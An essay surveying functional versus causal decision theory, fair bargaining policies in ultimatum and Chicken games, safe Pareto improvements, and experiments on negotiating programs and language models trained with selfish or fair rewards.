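The philosopher Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, accepts that being a different kind of agent can be advantageous, but denies that this makes the agent's acts rational. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin someone unless they pay $1, and predicts extremely reliably who will pay and targets only those people. An agent that follows functional decision theory refuses to pay, since agents who refuse seldom receive threats. Schwarz thinks refusing is insane, because the victim already faces the threat and can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

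Whether refusing is the better policy depends on how accurately the blackmailer predicts. Suppose ruin is equivalent to losing $1 million, and the blackmailer wrongly threatens refusers with probability *e*. A policy of refusing then costs 1,000,000*e* dollars on average, while a policy of paying costs 1 − *e* dollars, so refusing is better only if *e* is below about one in a million. With a less reliable blackmailer, a functional agent would pay the dollar too. The advice to refuse, which sounds insane, therefore applies only when refusers are almost never threatened.

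One commenter went further, arguing that with a perfect predictor, the cases in which functional agents do worse are impossible, since nobody would threaten them. Schwarz answered that he had meant predictors who sometimes err. He agreed that selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population. But he prefers to test a theory by its results in each decision problem, regardless of how the agent came to face it, and on that test causal agents generally do better. He admitted that he couldn't prove his test was the right one. The whole dispute is over how to measure performance. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) complains that writers often say one theory outperforms another without stating any measure.

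Schwarz also gives a case in which functional agents seem to do worse by either standard. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So he has children and is miserable, while a causal agent in his place has none and is better off. The commenter replied that the story needs an endless line of miserable ancestors who all used the theory. Schwarz said he couldn't see any statistical sense in which functional agents did better here.

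His more technical objection is that nobody has explained how to do the calculation in general. An algorithm's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. To assess an option it doesn't choose, a functional agent has to suppose that the algorithm's output differs from its actual output, which is like supposing that 7 is even. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main open question for the theory. According to Arbital, proof-based agents do compile and run, so at least part of the theory is exact for programs with known code. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that makes a certain choice, which is at least possible.

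In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill sharpened the blackmail objection. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will certainly kill the agent, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, put the bomb in the left box because it predicted that the agent would take the right one. A functional agent takes the left box and dies to save $100. Defenders answer that an agent with this policy almost never finds a bomb there, so the policy almost always saves $100. But MacAskill's agent can see the bomb, and the disagreement is again over whether to judge the policy or the act.

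MacAskill also argued that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm, because the answer depends on how we interpret their symbols. Many predictors also don't run the agent's algorithm. If a predictor relies on nationality because people from one country usually take one box, a functional agent has no reason to take one box, however accurate the predictor is. Defenders can accept this, since a different output wouldn't have changed the prediction. But it means functional agents get the million in fewer versions of Newcomb's problem than the usual story suggests. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), which defends the causal answer, adds that any viable theory has to work for actual problems with no fantastic elements.

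### Better reasoning or different values

Schwarz proposes building a successful agent by keeping causal decision theory and changing what the agent wants. If each prisoner cared about the other's sentence as much as its own, causal reasoning would lead both to stay silent. A commenter on *Decision Theories* had suggested the same remedy. In the dilemma used here, an agent always prefers to cooperate if it values the other player's payoff more than two thirds as much as its own.

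Such an agent gets $3 from its copy, as a selfish logical agent does. But it also cooperates with a player it knows will defect, and gets nothing, whereas a logical agent that knows it is facing a causal one defects and gets $1. The fairness-valuing agent with weights of 0.6 avoids that mistake, but if it reasons causally and isn't sure enough that its copy will cooperate, it defects and both copies get $1. A selfish logical agent only has to know that the other player is a copy, and doesn't need to estimate what that copy will do.

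A logical agent has to recognize its copies, and this recognition is as vulnerable to mimicry as a blush. A program that could pass for a copy and then defect would collect $5 each time. Programs can prevent this by reading each other's source code, but people have to judge whether a stranger reasons as they do from roughly the same evidence they would use to judge whether the stranger is fair.

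## Refusing unfair offers as a policy, without valuing fairness

A selfish logical agent can gain even when its opponent reasons differently, if the opponent can predict what the agent will do. In the ultimatum game over $10, the agent may refuse $1 even if it doesn't mind inequality, because proposers who foresee the refusal will offer more.

### How often to accept a low offer

The simplest policy of this kind is to accept $5 or more and refuse everything else. A proposer that predicts this will offer $5. But as Arbital points out, two players whose ideas of a fair share differ by one cent could then both get nothing. Arbital reports Yudkowsky's suggestion to refuse low offers only some of the time.

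Suppose the responder accepts an offer of *s*, below $5, with probability *p*. The proposer keeps 10 − *s* if the responder accepts and gets nothing otherwise, so it earns *p*(10 − *s*) on average. An even split would earn it $5. To make every lower offer less profitable than that, the responder needs *p*(10 − *s*) < 5, or

*p* < 5 / (10 − *s*).

At the limit, the proposer would average $5 from any low offer and have no reason to prefer an even split. Arbital therefore raises the fraction to the power of 1.01, which puts *p* slightly below the limit. The responder then accepts $4 about 83.2 per cent of the time and $3 about 71.2 per cent of the time, so these offers earn the proposer an average of $4.99 and $4.98. The penalty is tiny, and even a proposer that offered nothing would average $4.97. But a selfish proposer that predicts perfectly will still offer $5.

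Samin (2024) recommends the same rule in *How to Give in to Threats*. A commenter instead proposed accepting each offer with a probability proportional to its size, such as 40 per cent for $4 and 10 per cent for $1. Proposers would still do best to offer $5, but the responder would refuse even that half the time. Yudkowsky's rule creates the same incentive with as few refusals as possible.

Another Arbital page, *Ultimatum Game*, reports that people almost always accept $5 and refuse lower offers more often as the offers fall. This pattern is weak evidence that people follow anything like the rule, because it would also appear if each person had a fixed minimum and the minimums varied.

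### Comparison with an envious responder

A selfish proposer that can predict the responder offers $3.33 to a responder with an envy weight of 1. It offers $5 to a selfish responder that follows the rule, which is more than any amount of envy could secure. The selfish responder also gets more utility from its share, 5 compared with zero for the envious responder.

The results change if the proposer can't predict and makes everyone the same offer. The table gives the responder's average earnings, using Arbital's formula for the rule.

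| Proposer | Selfish causal responder | Envious responder (α = 1) | Selfish responder using the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the responder's answers | Smallest coin | $3.33 | $5.00 |
| Offers everyone $1 | $1.00 | $0 | $0.55 |
| Offers everyone $3 | $3.00 | $0 | $2.14 |
| Offers everyone $4 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $3.33 |
| Offers everyone $5 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |

A selfish responder would stop refusing unfair offers if it knew that its proposer couldn't predict what it would do, because refusing a fixed offer only loses money. A commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, a LessWrong post, argues that a responder facing a program that always offers 5 per cent should accept, even if it chooses its policy as a whole. An envious responder would still refuse, because it would rather have nothing than 5 per cent.

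Often the responder won't know which kind of proposer it faces. Suppose offers are in whole dollars, a share *m* of proposers can predict the responder's behaviour, and the rest always offer $1. A responder that accepts everything gets $1 from both kinds. One that follows the rule averages 5*m* + 0.55(1 − *m*) dollars, which is more than $1 if *m* is above about 10 per cent. Refusing everything below $5 is better than accepting everything only if *m* is above 20 per cent. Refusal can therefore be profitable when only a modest share of proposers can predict it, at least when accepting everything would earn as little as $1.

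### Agents with different ideas of fairness

The rule comes from a scheme for agents that honestly disagree about what is fair. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagines two agents that know each other's source code and play a Prisoner's Dilemma four times. In each round, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Their totals are (12, 12) if both always cooperate and (8, 8) if both always defect.

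One agent might insist on defecting once while the other always cooperates, which would give the first agent 14 and the second 9. If the second agent refuses, it gets only 8. Yudkowsky thinks it should refuse anyway, because otherwise agents that can read its code will offer it nothing better.

Now suppose the agents disagree less, with the first considering (12, 12) fair and the second (11, 13). (No mixture of the dilemma's outcomes gives (11, 13), so these numbers only illustrate the idea.) If the first agent accepted (11, 13), the second would gain from its self-serving idea of fairness, and other agents would have a reason to adopt similar ideas.

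However, the first agent can safely accept (10, 11), because the second then gets less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing to (12, 12). The second agent can accept for the same reason, since the first gets 10, less than the 11 that the second considers fair for the first. Both get more than the 8 they would each get without an agreement. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept less than one's fair share only if the other side also does worse than it would at one's own fair point.

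In practice, each agent could list deals, starting at its fair point and getting worse for both sides, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). Unless one of them has a very skewed idea of fairness, they should be able to agree on a deal from their lists. If not, they get what they would have got without a deal.

In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each player the amount the other player thinks they should get. The second player thinks the first should get 11, and the first thinks the second should get 12, so the result is (11, 12). Both get more than they would at (10, 11), and neither can raise its own payoff by changing its idea of fairness, because that idea determines only the other player's payoff.

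But an agent doesn't lower its own payoff by changing what it declares fair, either. The second agent could declare that (9, 14) was fair and still get 12, while the first agent's payoff would fall from 11 to 9. One commenter imagined "pirates", agents that choose whatever hurts the other player most when their own payoff is the same either way. Pirates could punish the first agent, or threaten to, without lowering their own payoff. Under Yudkowsky's scheme, the same change would lower it.

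Yudkowsky added that a few gullible agents could worsen outcomes for a whole population that used Armstrong's version. If some agents accept (9, 14) as fair, an agent that claims 14 gains when it meets one of them and loses nothing otherwise, so everyone has a reason to claim 14. When two agents that claim 14 meet, each thinks the other should get 9, so both get 9. Another commenter replied that Armstrong's version is Yudkowsky's with the penalty set at zero. Larger penalties do more to discourage self-serving claims but waste more when the disagreement is honest.

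A further comment brought in chance. The first agent could accept (11, 13) with a probability of 80 per cent and otherwise fall back on (8, 8). The second would average 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, exactly what it would get from (12, 12), while the first would average 10.4. Samin notes that this leaves the second agent indifferent, so the first should accept slightly less often. With that correction, it is the same rule as the one for the ultimatum game. If the other side would get *F* at the fair point, *x* from the deal it demands and *d* without a deal, one should accept with a probability just below

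(*F* − *d*) / (*x* − *d*).

| Demand | *F* | *d* | *x* | Limit on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proposer offers $4 and keeps $6 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 83% |
| The second agent insists on (11, 13) | 12 | 8 | 13 | 80% |
| A driver in Chicken refuses to swerve | 2 | −100 | 5 | 97% |

The last row is Samin's example, the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both. If one driver threatens not to swerve, the other can make the threat unprofitable by giving way only 97 per cent of the time, which avoids most of the crashes that never giving way would cause.

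### Where the fair point comes from

The formula works for any amount *t* that the responder considers its fair share. If the responder accepts any smaller offer *s* with a probability just below (10 − *t*)/(10 − *s*), a selfish proposer that predicts this will offer *t*. With *t* = 9, the proposer offers $9 and keeps $1. According to Arbital, a logical responder would refuse less than $9 from a causal proposer that was certain to predict the refusal. A selfish responder that reasons about policies will therefore demand almost everything from an opponent that always gives in.

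The policy needs a separate definition of fairness to arrive at the $5. Yudkowsky says he is assuming a "magical" definition of the fair outcome and asking only how to use it. He can't define it as equal utility, because different agents' utilities have no common scale. Doubling all of one agent's utilities doesn't change its choices, but it turns (12, 12) into (24, 12). According to Arbital, nobody can yet derive the fair point from more basic principles, and doing so may be impossible.

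One candidate for the fair split, mentioned on Arbital, is the Shapley value, which gives each player the average of what it adds across every order in which the players could join. If both players are needed to get the $10, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds $10, so each gets $5. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post preferred to maximize the product of the two players' gains over what they would get without a deal. The resulting split doesn't depend on how either player's utilities are scaled, and it is also $5 each when refusal leaves both with nothing.

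Reasonable standards can still give different splits. In the Jena experiment, where failing to agree left the proposer with €2 and the responder with nothing, an equal split of the €12 would give each player €6. If utility equals money, the commenter's formula gives the responder €5 and the proposer €7. A selfish agent has to choose between these splits by asking which one other agents will insist on, rather than which is really fair.

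*Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* tries to derive the even split from similarity between the players. If both players have probably made the same commitments, a commitment to take nearly everything will usually end in a refusal, whereas a commitment to offer half and accept no less will succeed. But similarity explains only why the players would agree, not why they would split the money evenly. An agent that always offered and accepted $20 out of $100 would also agree with its copy. It would earn $80 as proposer and $20 as responder, the same total as an agent that always split evenly.

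The selfish agent therefore uses a notion of fairness without valuing fairness. It would accept $9, and it refuses $4 only because of what proposers would do if it didn't. It needs an expectation about what split other agents will treat as fair, like that of the selfish learner that always demanded half. Arbital compares the fair amount to a Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. When everyone else treats $5 as the responder's share, a responder that insists on more is refused or offered less than it will accept, and one that settles for less gets less. If everyone treated $7 as the responder's share, that would be just as stable.

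### Who commits first

A causal agent can get the same results if it can commit in advance. In an example from *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, a responder promises to give a friend $10,000 if she accepts less than $99.99 out of $100. A proposer who knows about the promise has to offer her $99.99 to get a cent. Her extra money comes from being predictable, not from better reasoning. As in DiGiovanni's coin-toss example, the logical agent keeps an advantage only where there was no chance to commit beforehand.

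The proposer can also bind himself in advance to offering only a cent. If he does this before the responder makes her promise, a causal responder takes the cent, so each of them tries to commit first.

A reader of Samin's post illustrated the objection with a rock that has "$9" painted on it. The rock will never change its demand, so an agent that wants money seems forced to take the remaining $1. Samin replies that the agent should apply the acceptance rule however the demand came about. The rock then gets its $9 slightly less than 5/9 of the time and averages just under $5, so a proposer gains nothing by committing irrevocably to a $9 demand. The responder doesn't need to commit first, because it gives early commitments no special weight.

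But another reader objected that a driver who sees a real boulder rolling towards the car should swerve. Samin agrees, since no policy for dealing with boulders affects how many fall. The agent should resist only boulders that somebody sent to influence it. Similarly, a homeowner should keep paying a bank that would otherwise repossess the house for its own benefit, because the bank isn't making a threat in this sense.

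An agent that wants to exploit such a responder should therefore try to look like a natural boulder. One commenter suggested that companies already do something like this when they send customer service staff with no authority to negotiate. Another replied that whoever sent the "boulder" still benefits and should count as the real player. That is correct, but it only helps a responder who can find out who the sender is.

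Repeated offers cause another difficulty, because a proposer can open with $1 and raise the offer slightly after each refusal until the responder happens to accept. Even if the responder announces that after refusing one offer it will consider only fair ones, the proposer can open with $1, which succeeds about five times in nine, and offer $5 if that fails. The proposer then averages about $7.22. Someone in the discussion suggested that the responder refuse all opening offers, explain its rule and then apply it to a final offer. The commenter who had raised the problem wasn't convinced, because a proposer may have good reasons to improve its offer, such as having learned more about the value of the goods, and the responder can't always tell whether it does.

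### When both sides refuse

The acceptance rule wastes little money when the players have similar ideas of fairness. If the proposer offers $4 and the responder thinks it should get $5, they reach a deal about 83 per cent of the time. If the proposer offers $1 and the responder thinks it should get $9, the responder accepts only one time in nine, and together they average $1.11 out of $10.

DiGiovanni doubts that agents can rely on being close. A policy of demanding a fair share and refusing less works if nearly everyone adopts it, or if opponents look at the policy and choose their best response. But the agent refuses to adapt to its opponent's policy because it fears exploitation, and the opponent may refuse for the same reason. Each may then make a large demand, hoping the other will give way. DiGiovanni argues that updateless reasoning doesn't solve this, because two agents that both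 ignore information that would weaken their bargaining position are again playing Chicken, with neither able to see the other's move.

A commenter on DiGiovanni's post suggested that an agent might see from its opponent's code that a high demand would fail, or learn from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair deals. DiGiovanni answered that an agent committed to a high demand can reason the same way and expect others to adjust to it. He still thinks fair demands are generally safer, since more agents will accept them. He also expects that smart agents will usually avoid disastrous conflicts, but he objects to treating this as guaranteed.

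He also gives an example in which an agent would refuse to join Yudkowsky's 2013 scheme. One AI, Friendly, shares human aims, and another, Clippy, doesn't. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down rather than fight. If Clippy joined the scheme, Friendly would know that a disagreement could no longer lead to the worst kind of conflict and might demand more, so Clippy stays out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demands if Clippy joined, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded otherwise.

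Existing logical decision theories don't guarantee that agents who follow them will refuse unfair demands either. Arbital describes a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third option that costs both players $100. A sufficiently clever opponent chooses this option unless it predicts that the logical agent will cooperate unconditionally. Under the current formula, the agent surrenders because that policy has the best result. According to Arbital, an agent following a better theory would refuse, but deriving such a theory is an open problem.

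The LessWrong post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent AI could resist such pressure by committing before it simulated its opponent. In April 2025, its author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and made a weaker claim, that the proposed solution can prevent a disaster if both sides race to commit and their demands conflict only slightly.

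### Making clashes less costly

Researchers have more recently tried to reduce the harm from a clash without first settling what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants that have to arrange a meeting between the two people they represent. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get nothing. This can happen because each assistant may insist on the slot its own person prefers, expecting the other to yield. To reduce the risk of missing the meeting, each assistant can submit a program that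 makes its usual demand but switches to slot 3 if the two demands clash and the other program will switch too.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, each player is at least as well off being willing to renegotiate up to a particular point. At that point, each player gets the lowest payoff it could have in any efficient outcome, which is 1 in the meeting example. The players must be able to read each other's programs exactly and be sure that nobody will punish a program for being willing to renegotiate. The guarantee doesn't help in the division of $10, because giving all the money to one player is efficient and leaves the other with zero.

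*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes players who replace a game with one that has the same strategic structure but better payoffs. In its version of Chicken, two drivers each choose to dare or swerve. Each gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. The players agree beforehand to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and to let the answers determine what they actually do and what they pay each other. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5.

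| Choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The players can do this because the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would normally never concede, since swerving is always better. Under the agreement, if the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays the second 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3.

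Since all the payoffs have changed in the same proportion, each driver has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. If they play the new game as they would have played the old one, neither can end up worse off, and they don't have to agree on who would have won. If each expects the other to swerve, they will still clash, but the clash will harm them much less.

This method doesn't work for every bargaining problem. When two players name shares of $10 at the same time, both $5–$5 and $6–$4 are efficient, so the new game has to keep the payoffs from both splits the same. A rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, so the players still get nothing when their demands are incompatible. Payments between the players don't help, because the total can't exceed $10. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an improvement is possible in almost any game whose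 total payoff varies if an outside party buys a contract tied to the outcome. In an earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), they found that deciding whether a safe improvement exists can be computationally hard under some kinds of commitment.

Agents may also decline to use an improvement that exists. AI systems or the people supervising them might already have made commitments that rule it out, as DiGiovanni (2026) notes in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk.

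## Negotiating programs trained to be selfish or fair

When a person negotiates well, it is hard to tell whether their values helped or whether they had a good sense of what the other side would accept. With software, an experimenter can vary the two separately. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained six small programs to negotiate in English, varying what each was rewarded for and whom it practised with.

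### How the programs learned

In the task, two players exchange messages to divide a few books, hats and balls. The players value the items differently, so a good deal can give each of them more than half of the maximum 10 points. If they don't agree, both get nothing.

The researchers first trained a program to imitate human negotiators, using 5,808 conversations. About 80 per cent of these ended in a deal, and the program learned to agree to almost anything. In one conversation it accepted a deal that gave it 0 points and its partner 8.

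They then trained copies of the imitator by reinforcement learning, which makes a program more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The reward for selfish programs was their own points, and the reward for fair programs was the Fehr–Schmidt utility of the result, with envy and guilt weights of 0.75. A fair program that gets 8 points while its partner gets 0 receives a reward of 8 − 0.75 × 8 = 2, compared with 5 for a 5–5 deal. It therefore learns to make moderate demands even if its partner would agree to anything.

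One selfish and one fair program practised with the imitator. Two more selfish programs and two more fair ones then each practised with one of these first two, which were no longer being trained. If a practice conversation reached 20 messages, it ended and both sides got 0 points. The selfish practice partner rarely compromised, so a program that refused to give way to it usually got nothing.

### What they earned from people

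Each program then negotiated with about 100 people recruited online, who could walk away without a deal.

| Reward | Practice partner | Program's points | Person's points | No deal | Program's points when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitator | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5% | 6.32 |
| Fair | Fair | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6% | 6.43 |
| Fair | Selfish | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5% | 6.12 |
| Selfish | Imitator | 5.58 | 4.70 | 20% | 6.96 |
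| Selfish | Fair | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24% | 6.88 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 5.90 | 6.18 | 10% | 6.54 |

The fair program that practised with a fair partner earned the most, but the programs' own scores did not differ significantly. The selfish programs got significantly better terms when they reached a deal, but they lost this advantage because people walked away from them more often.

The selfish program that practised with the imitator did best in the head-to-head comparison, finishing 0.88 points ahead of its human partners on average, but it earned less than every other program except the selfish one that practised with a fair partner. In the same-seat comparison, a fair reward added 0.41 points for programs that practised with the imitator and 0.84 for those that practised with a fair partner, but made almost no difference (−0.10) for those that practised with a selfish partner. These differences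 are small relative to the uncertainty in the averages, but they suggest that fairness mainly made up for a lack of experience with partners who refuse, since a selfish program with this experience did about as well as a fair one.

Chawla and colleagues call the selfish program that practiced with a selfish partner superior, largely because it and its human partners had the highest combined score, 12.09 points. Someone who cared only about the points a program earned for its owner would have no clear reason to prefer this program to a fair one.

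Its extra joint points may come from a reward that doesn't fall when the other player does better. In one conversation, a person valued a single book at 10 points and everything else at zero. The program let them have the book and took items worth 7 points to itself. Under the fair reward, this deal would be worth 7 − 0.75 × 3 = 4.75, slightly less than an even 5–5 deal. The researchers also describe a reward with envy but no guilt. They didn't train a program on it, so the experiment can't show whether envy or guilt made the fair programs more moderate.

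The human test has some weaknesses. Besides their basic pay, participants could win $10 in a lottery with 15 winners. Their chances depended partly on their scores, so they lost very little by walking away. In nearly 30 per cent of conversations, the person and the program recorded different deals, and the researchers usually had to work out by hand what the two had agreed.

### Programs against each other

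The researchers also ran 388 conversations between each pair of programs. The table shows the average points for three of the programs. Each score belongs to the program listed on the left.

| Program | Against fair (practised with imitator) | Against selfish (practised with imitator) | Against selfish (practised with selfish) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair (practised with imitator) | 6.65 | 4.72 | 6.87 |
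| Selfish (practised with imitator) | 8.67 | 1.07 | 5.87 |
| Selfish (practised with selfish) | 6.85 | 5.68 | 5.88 |

Two selfish programs that had practised only with the imitator failed to agree about five times in six, and each earned 1.07. A fair program earned 4.72 against the same kind of selfish program by settling for the smaller share. Against a fair opponent, the selfish program earned 8.67 and a fair one earned 6.65. With these payoffs, the choice between being selfish and being fair is in effect a game of Chicken. In a population of only these two types, the selfish type would earn more whenever more than about 64 per cent of its opponents were fair.

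The selfish program that practised with a selfish partner did not do disastrously against any opponent. It averaged about 6.2 points across all six opponents, the same as the fair program that practised with a fair partner. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the best program for its owner might be one that learns from many kinds of partners and adjusts to each. They tried to train such a program, but training became unstable when the partner varied.

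### Predicting people and aiming at equality

*Learning Social Preferences in Games* (Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2004) describes an earlier program that earned more by learning about people's values instead of acquiring similar ones. In the game, two players trade coloured tiles that they need to cross a board. One proposes a single exchange, and the other accepts or refuses it. The researchers recorded 192 games between people and used them to estimate how much responders cared about their own gain, the joint gain and being ahead of the proposer. The program then made the offer with the highest expected score for itself, allowing for the chance of refusal.

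Over 21 games, the learning program scored 2,880. People playing as proposers in the same games scored 2,440, and a program that proposed the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two players' gains, scored 2,400. A program that followed the selfish equilibrium scored 2,100. It offered the exchange that was best for itself among those that left the responder no worse off, and people refused 8 of its 21 offers. In one game, the proposer would have 75 points and the responder 150 without a trade. The equilibrium program proposed 180 for itself and 155 for the responder, who refused. The learning program proposed 170 each and gained 95 points when the responder accepted. Both programs were equally selfish and reasoned causally, but the learning program had more accurate beliefs about people. The evaluation used only ten people, and the learning program's lead over the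 human proposers was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

Shea and Yu (2024), in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, instead built a program that aims for equal gains. It sells a used car. The seller must get at least $12,500, and the buyer can pay at most $13,500. In training, the program's reward was the smaller of the two players' gains, but this reward became a penalty if the program got less than an equal share. A language model suggested offers, and the program searched ahead to choose among them.

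In 30 negotiations with people, it sold the car for $13,032 on average, a gain of $532. GPT-4, acting as the seller on written instructions, averaged $12,702, a gain of $202. Aiming for equality can thus earn a seller more if the alternative is to give in too easily. But the two sellers also differed in how they planned, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of fairness. The averages also exclude conversations in which either seller accepted less than its minimum and those that people broke off when a profitable deal was available. All the broken-off conversations were with GPT-4.

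When GPT-4 was the buyer, the fair program averaged $13,062. Three of the other sellers averaged more, including a version of GPT-4 that had improved its instructions by negotiating with itself ($13,242).

### Language models with selfish or moral values

There is little evidence on what newer language models earn with different values. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o, each on 400 worked solutions to sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas. One set of solutions was selfish, while the other followed Alger and Weibull's *homo moralis*, giving equal weight to the agent's own payoff and to the payoff it would get if both players acted alike. The researchers then asked each model what it would do in several games against an unspecified participant.

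The paper doesn't report earnings for these games, but they can be calculated from the models' choices. In one sequential dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each player 65 points and mutual defection gave each 25, while a lone defector got 90 and a lone cooperator 10. Both models always cooperated as first mover. When the first mover cooperated, the moral model always cooperated in return and the selfish model always defected. The following table shows what each model would earn on average across the two roles. The last column is based on the choices of 112 people in an earlier experiment.

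| | Against the selfish model | Against the moral model | Against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish model | 50 | 77.5 | 35 |
| Moral model | 37.5 | 65 | 32 |

Two moral models would earn more than two selfish ones, but when a moral and a selfish model are compared in the same role, the selfish one earns more against every opponent. Theories in which players can't see each other's values predict this, because the first mover doesn't know which model it faces.

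But the selfish model did not always act selfishly. Given its stated beliefs, it should have defected as first mover. In an ultimatum game over 100 points, it always refused an offer of 15, although refusing left it with 10. When told rather than trained to be selfish or moral, GPT-4o cooperated at high rates either way. None of these models played much like people. For example, untrained GPT-4o cooperated as first mover in 97 per cent of the dilemmas, while people did so in 30 per cent.

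Lu and colleagues also had pairs of models set prices for competing products, in three runs of 300 rounds. When the instructions encouraged high prices, the moral models charged less than the selfish ones, and when the instructions encouraged competition, they often charged slightly less than the competitive equilibrium price. This benefited customers but earned the models less profit than the equilibrium price would have. A seller following the moral formula would charge more than the equilibrium price, because it would give weight to the profit it would make if both sellers charged the same. The models had evidently not learned to apply the formula to a new game.

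In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025), six language models played 2,700 ultimatum games over $10 with instructions to be greedy, fair or selfless. After a refusal, the proposer could make another offer, up to five in all. Two fair players always agreed and divided the money about equally. Greedy proposers kept an average of 60 to 64 per cent when they reached a deal, which they did in about 94 per cent of games with greedy responders and 95 per cent of games with selfless ones. A greedy proposer would therefore average between $5.60 and $6.10, more than the $5 or so that a fair proposer got from a fair responder. Greedy proposers lost little money to refusals because the players forfeited the $10 only after the fifth one.

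Fair players did better on a separate measure, which compared each player's shares with what the researchers expected of a person with the same attitude. The researchers also asked some models to reason about the other player's beliefs, desires and intentions, which seemed to make their play more human-like in some roles. But most of the effects of different ways of reasoning disappeared in an analysis that accounted for similarities between related games.

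### Negotiators trained for profit

Other recent work trains language models to earn as much as possible for themselves. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model learned from its economic results and obtained more than twice the gains of much larger models, including a version of GPT-5.4. Selfish training can be very effective, but comparing this model with larger general-purpose models doesn't show whether a fair reward would have worked better or worse.

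The reward also has to favour sensible refusals over harmful deals. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes models that had learned by imitation to turn down bad deals, then became less selective during reinforcement learning. The reward was zero for both a sensible refusal and a harmful acceptance. The paper proposes a penalty for deals worse than no deal, and practice with many opponents so that a model doesn't just learn to exploit one. The selfish programs that practised with the imitator had the opposite problem, because they rarely lost a deal with it by asking for too much.

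*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) rewards sellers for their own utility and adds a fixed penalty if they fail to reach a deal. The penalty gives a seller a selfish reason to compromise, but it may also lead the seller to accept an offer it would do better to refuse.

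## Whether agents with different values can be compared

Chawla and colleagues could rank their negotiating programs because they scored all of them by points, although half had learned to pursue a different reward. A one-sided deal that succeeded under the selfish reward could be worth less than an even split under the fair one. The objector in the comments on *Conceptual problems with utility functions* raised this difficulty by asking how one agent can do better than another with different values.

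### Utility has no common scale

In the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma with visible values, a fair second mover with envy and guilt weights of 0.6 gets $3 and a utility of 3, while a selfish one gets $1 and a utility of 1. The fair agent seems to do better on both measures.

But these utilities only describe each agent's preferences, including its preferences among gambles. If we multiply all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number, or add the same number to all of them, the agent still makes the same choices. The table rescales the fair agent's utilities in this way but not the selfish agent's.

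| Fair agent's scale | Both cooperate | It exploits a cooperator | Both defect | Selfish agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the formula | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Divided by 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Minus 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The fair agent returns cooperation on all three scales, but on the last two its utility (0.75 and 0) is lower than the selfish agent's utility of 1.

Two agents' choices don't show that one wants $3 as much as the other does, even if the agents differ only by a small tweak. The commenter who wanted to compare such agents could argue that dollars are a natural unit, because utility in the Fehr–Schmidt formula equals dollars whenever payoffs are equal. But that equality is only a convenient way to write the formula.

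*Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* distinguishes two kinds of comparison. We might compare levels, asking whether one person is as well off in one situation as another person is in another. Or we might compare differences, asking whether one person gains as much from a change as another does. People's choices don't settle either question.

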